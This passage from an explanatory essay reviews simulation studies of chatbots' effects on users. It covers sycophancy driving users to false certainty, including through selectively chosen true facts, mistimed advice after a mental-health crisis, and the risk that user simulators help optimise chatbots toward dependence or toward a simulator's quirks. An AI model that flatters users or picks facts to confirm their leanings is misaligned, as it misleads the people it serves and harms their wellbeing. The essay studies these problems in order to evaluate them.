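The update is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of the false answer divided by the probability of the true one:

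new odds = old odds × P(claim if the false answer were right) / P(claim if the true answer is right)

Each claim for the false answer multiplies the user's odds on the false answer by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each claim for the true answer divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, she becomes 99 per cent sure of the false answer once she has heard 12 more claims for it than against it, because 99 per cent confidence requires odds of 99 and 1.5<sup>12</sup> is about 130.

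This rarely happens with an impartial chatbot. Even with unlimited rounds, the chance is (0.4 / 0.6)<sup>12</sup>, or 0.8 per cent. If half the replies are sycophantic, the chance rises to about 31 per cent. The user leans slightly towards the false answer by chance and says so. The chatbot then supports it, which makes her more likely to say it again. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. False certainty was significantly more common at every level above zero, including 10 per cent, than at zero, and it affected half the users when every reply was sycophantic. A chatbot that invented claims at random also misled users, but less often, because its inventions did not follow their opinions.

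The researchers then tried two remedies. The first, limiting the chatbot to true facts, helped but did not solve the problem, because a truthful chatbot can still select which facts to mention. When the user leans towards the false answer, at least one of the two facts supports that answer in 64 per cent of rounds (1 − 0.6<sup>2</sup>), and a sycophantic chatbot will always mention such a fact. An impartial chatbot mentions one in only 40 per cent of rounds.

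The other remedy was to make the simulated user aware that the chatbot may be sycophantic, so that she estimates how often it is from its replies. She was much harder to mislead, but when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, she still became certain of something false more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 per cent, she tended to notice the sycophancy and stop trusting the chatbot. Selected truths misled her more effectively than invented claims, probably because they are harder to detect.

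These results come from simulations rather than a formal proof, but one well-defined example is enough to refute the idea that only careless or irrational people can talk themselves into a delusion with a chatbot's help. The simulations can't show how often this happens to real users. The researchers chose the settings arbitrarily from a range that seemed plausible, and they report that other settings change the overall rates but not the pattern.

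The rates depend heavily on the assumption that the user hears about the question only from the chatbot. Suppose that in every round she also picks up one fact at random from another source, such as a friend or a newspaper, with the same 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. Her chance of ever becoming falsely certain then drops from 31 to about 13 per cent when half the chatbot's replies are sycophantic. This fits the isolation that often appears in reports of chatbot-related delusions, although the delusion could also cause the isolation.

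Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. But real people may be more resistant in some ways. The simulated user takes every reply seriously and never forgets one, while a real user may ignore much of what a chatbot writes. Effects on real people can also fade, as most of the effect of a persuasive conversation about British policy had after ten months. To estimate the rate in real people, researchers would have to measure how far each reply moves their confidence, how long the change lasts and what else they hear in the meantime.

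### Sixty sessions with a crisis in the middle

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) simulated much longer contact than most evaluations do, to test whether a chatbot that remembers its user gives suitable support in the weeks after a crisis. The researchers started with real chat histories of at least six months from 22 people. A language model condensed each history into a series of stages in the person's life. The researchers then varied each person's tone and knowledge of health to produce 1,584 personas.

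Each persona talked to a chatbot with memory for 60 sessions. In two of the three versions, a script made the user disclose suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety halfway through. The user never mentioned the crisis again in one of these versions and came back to it one to three times in the other. The third version was a control with no crisis. Three kinds of crisis and three versions for each persona produced 14,256 simulations. These simulations were based on only 22 people, so the team averaged the timing results for each person before comparing conditions.

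The researchers worked with three mental-health professionals to define when advice comes too early or too late. For example, it is too early to urge someone to plan long-term therapy while they are still overwhelmed, and too late to offer only breathing exercises to someone who is asking for a therapist. Language models labelled the advice, and people checked samples of the labels.

| Share of the chatbot's advice | After the user raised the crisis | Matched calm stretches |
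|---|---|---|
| Well timed | 80.6% | 85.1% |
| Premature | 7.4% | 2.3% |

Premature advice was most common, at 18.4 per cent, when the user became distressed and then withdrew from the subject. The chatbot gave advice that the clinicians considered harmful or unhelpful in only about 2 per cent of sessions. It much more often left out something they expected, such as asking how the user was doing or helping to plan a next step. When the user never returned to the crisis, the omission rate was 83 per cent for anxiety and about 60 per cent for the other two crises. A test that scored single replies for harmful content would have missed most of these problems.

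But the clinicians' expectations are not evidence of what helps. Min and colleagues point out that asking about an old crisis could prevent a relapse or be an unwelcome reminder. They did not measure anyone's wellbeing, so the simulation does not show which is more likely.

The simulated users passed a check on realism. Three reviewers judged whether messages fitted a persona, without knowing that some came from the real person. They accepted 87.9 per cent of the simulated messages and 88.0 per cent of the real ones. But the check covered only five people and single messages, so it could not show whether a real person would go through the same sequence over 60 sessions.

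The simulated users in this study change over time, but the chatbot's advice does not determine how. Each time a user came back to the crisis, the program drew one of four scripts at random, with a 50 per cent chance of recovery and a 20 per cent chance of a stall. Those odds were the same whether the chatbot had been helpful or useless, so the study can't show that bad timing slows recovery. Min and colleagues accept this limit, saying that their findings describe chatbots, not real users, and that simulation is much better for auditing what an AI system would do than for predicting what a person would do.

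### Whether a good simulator could be misused

One reader of Steinhardt's proposal objected that a simulator able to show how a chatbot changes people over months would also be useful to anyone who wanted to change them. Another worried that companies could optimise their chatbots against any test accurate enough to detect dangerous effects, and preferred independent surveys of users, tied to records of their chatbot use.

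Steinhardt agreed that the risk deserves attention but thought it small for the short simulations he has in mind, which don't model lasting change in the user. An unscrupulous company that wanted certain short-term responses could already experiment on its own customers, so a simulator would add little. Simulators mainly benefit outside evaluators, who have few users of their own. For long-term effects, he would rely on data from real people.

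The reply is convincing for short tests by companies with many users, but not for a simulator of lasting change. To find out which of 100 chatbot personalities makes people most dependent after a year, even a company with millions of users would have to wait a year, and its customers, employees or regulators might notice the harm in the meantime. An accurate simulator could give the answer in a day without harming test users who might complain. It would also help those who have no customers to experiment on, such as a new company or a government that wants to influence people abroad.

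At present, a simulator of how a person changes over time would probably mislead anyone who used it to optimise a chatbot's effects on people. Nobody has shown that a simulator can predict how people change over months, so the optimisation might mostly exploit the simulator's mistakes. If researchers checked simulators against long human trials and corrected them, the simulators would become useful for safety, but they would also make it easier to design chatbots that change people in harmful ways.

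Optimising against a simulator can also go wrong when the company means well. Mitchell and colleagues propose using long-term measurements as feedback in training, so that chatbots learn to support users' wellbeing over time instead of pleasing them in the moment. Li and colleagues see a similar use for simulated users, but warn that training could end up serving the simulator's quirks instead of people's real needs. In the three-variable example, a company that trained its chatbot to minimise the woman's anxiety over the first four weeks would get one that tells her to stay at home. Evaluators could partly guard against this by keeping a separate simulator that developers never use for training, and by testing the finished chatbot on people.

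Steinhardt's distinction between short and long simulations also needs adjusting. The 60-session study measured only a chatbot's conduct, but a short test would have missed the mistimed advice because the mistiming depended on earlier sessions. The potential for misuse depends more on whether the simulated user changes in response to the chatbot than on the simulation's length. A long simulation with scripted changes shows how a chatbot treats someone in each state, but not how to move a person between states.

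Steinhardt can decide what his own team builds, but other researchers are already working on simulated users that change in response to what happens to them, often to train better assistants. An evaluator could publish a chatbot's scores and keep the simulator private, but this would make the results harder for outsiders to check. Li and colleagues have published their code and plan to release their data and trained models once they have permission from the journal that published the cases.
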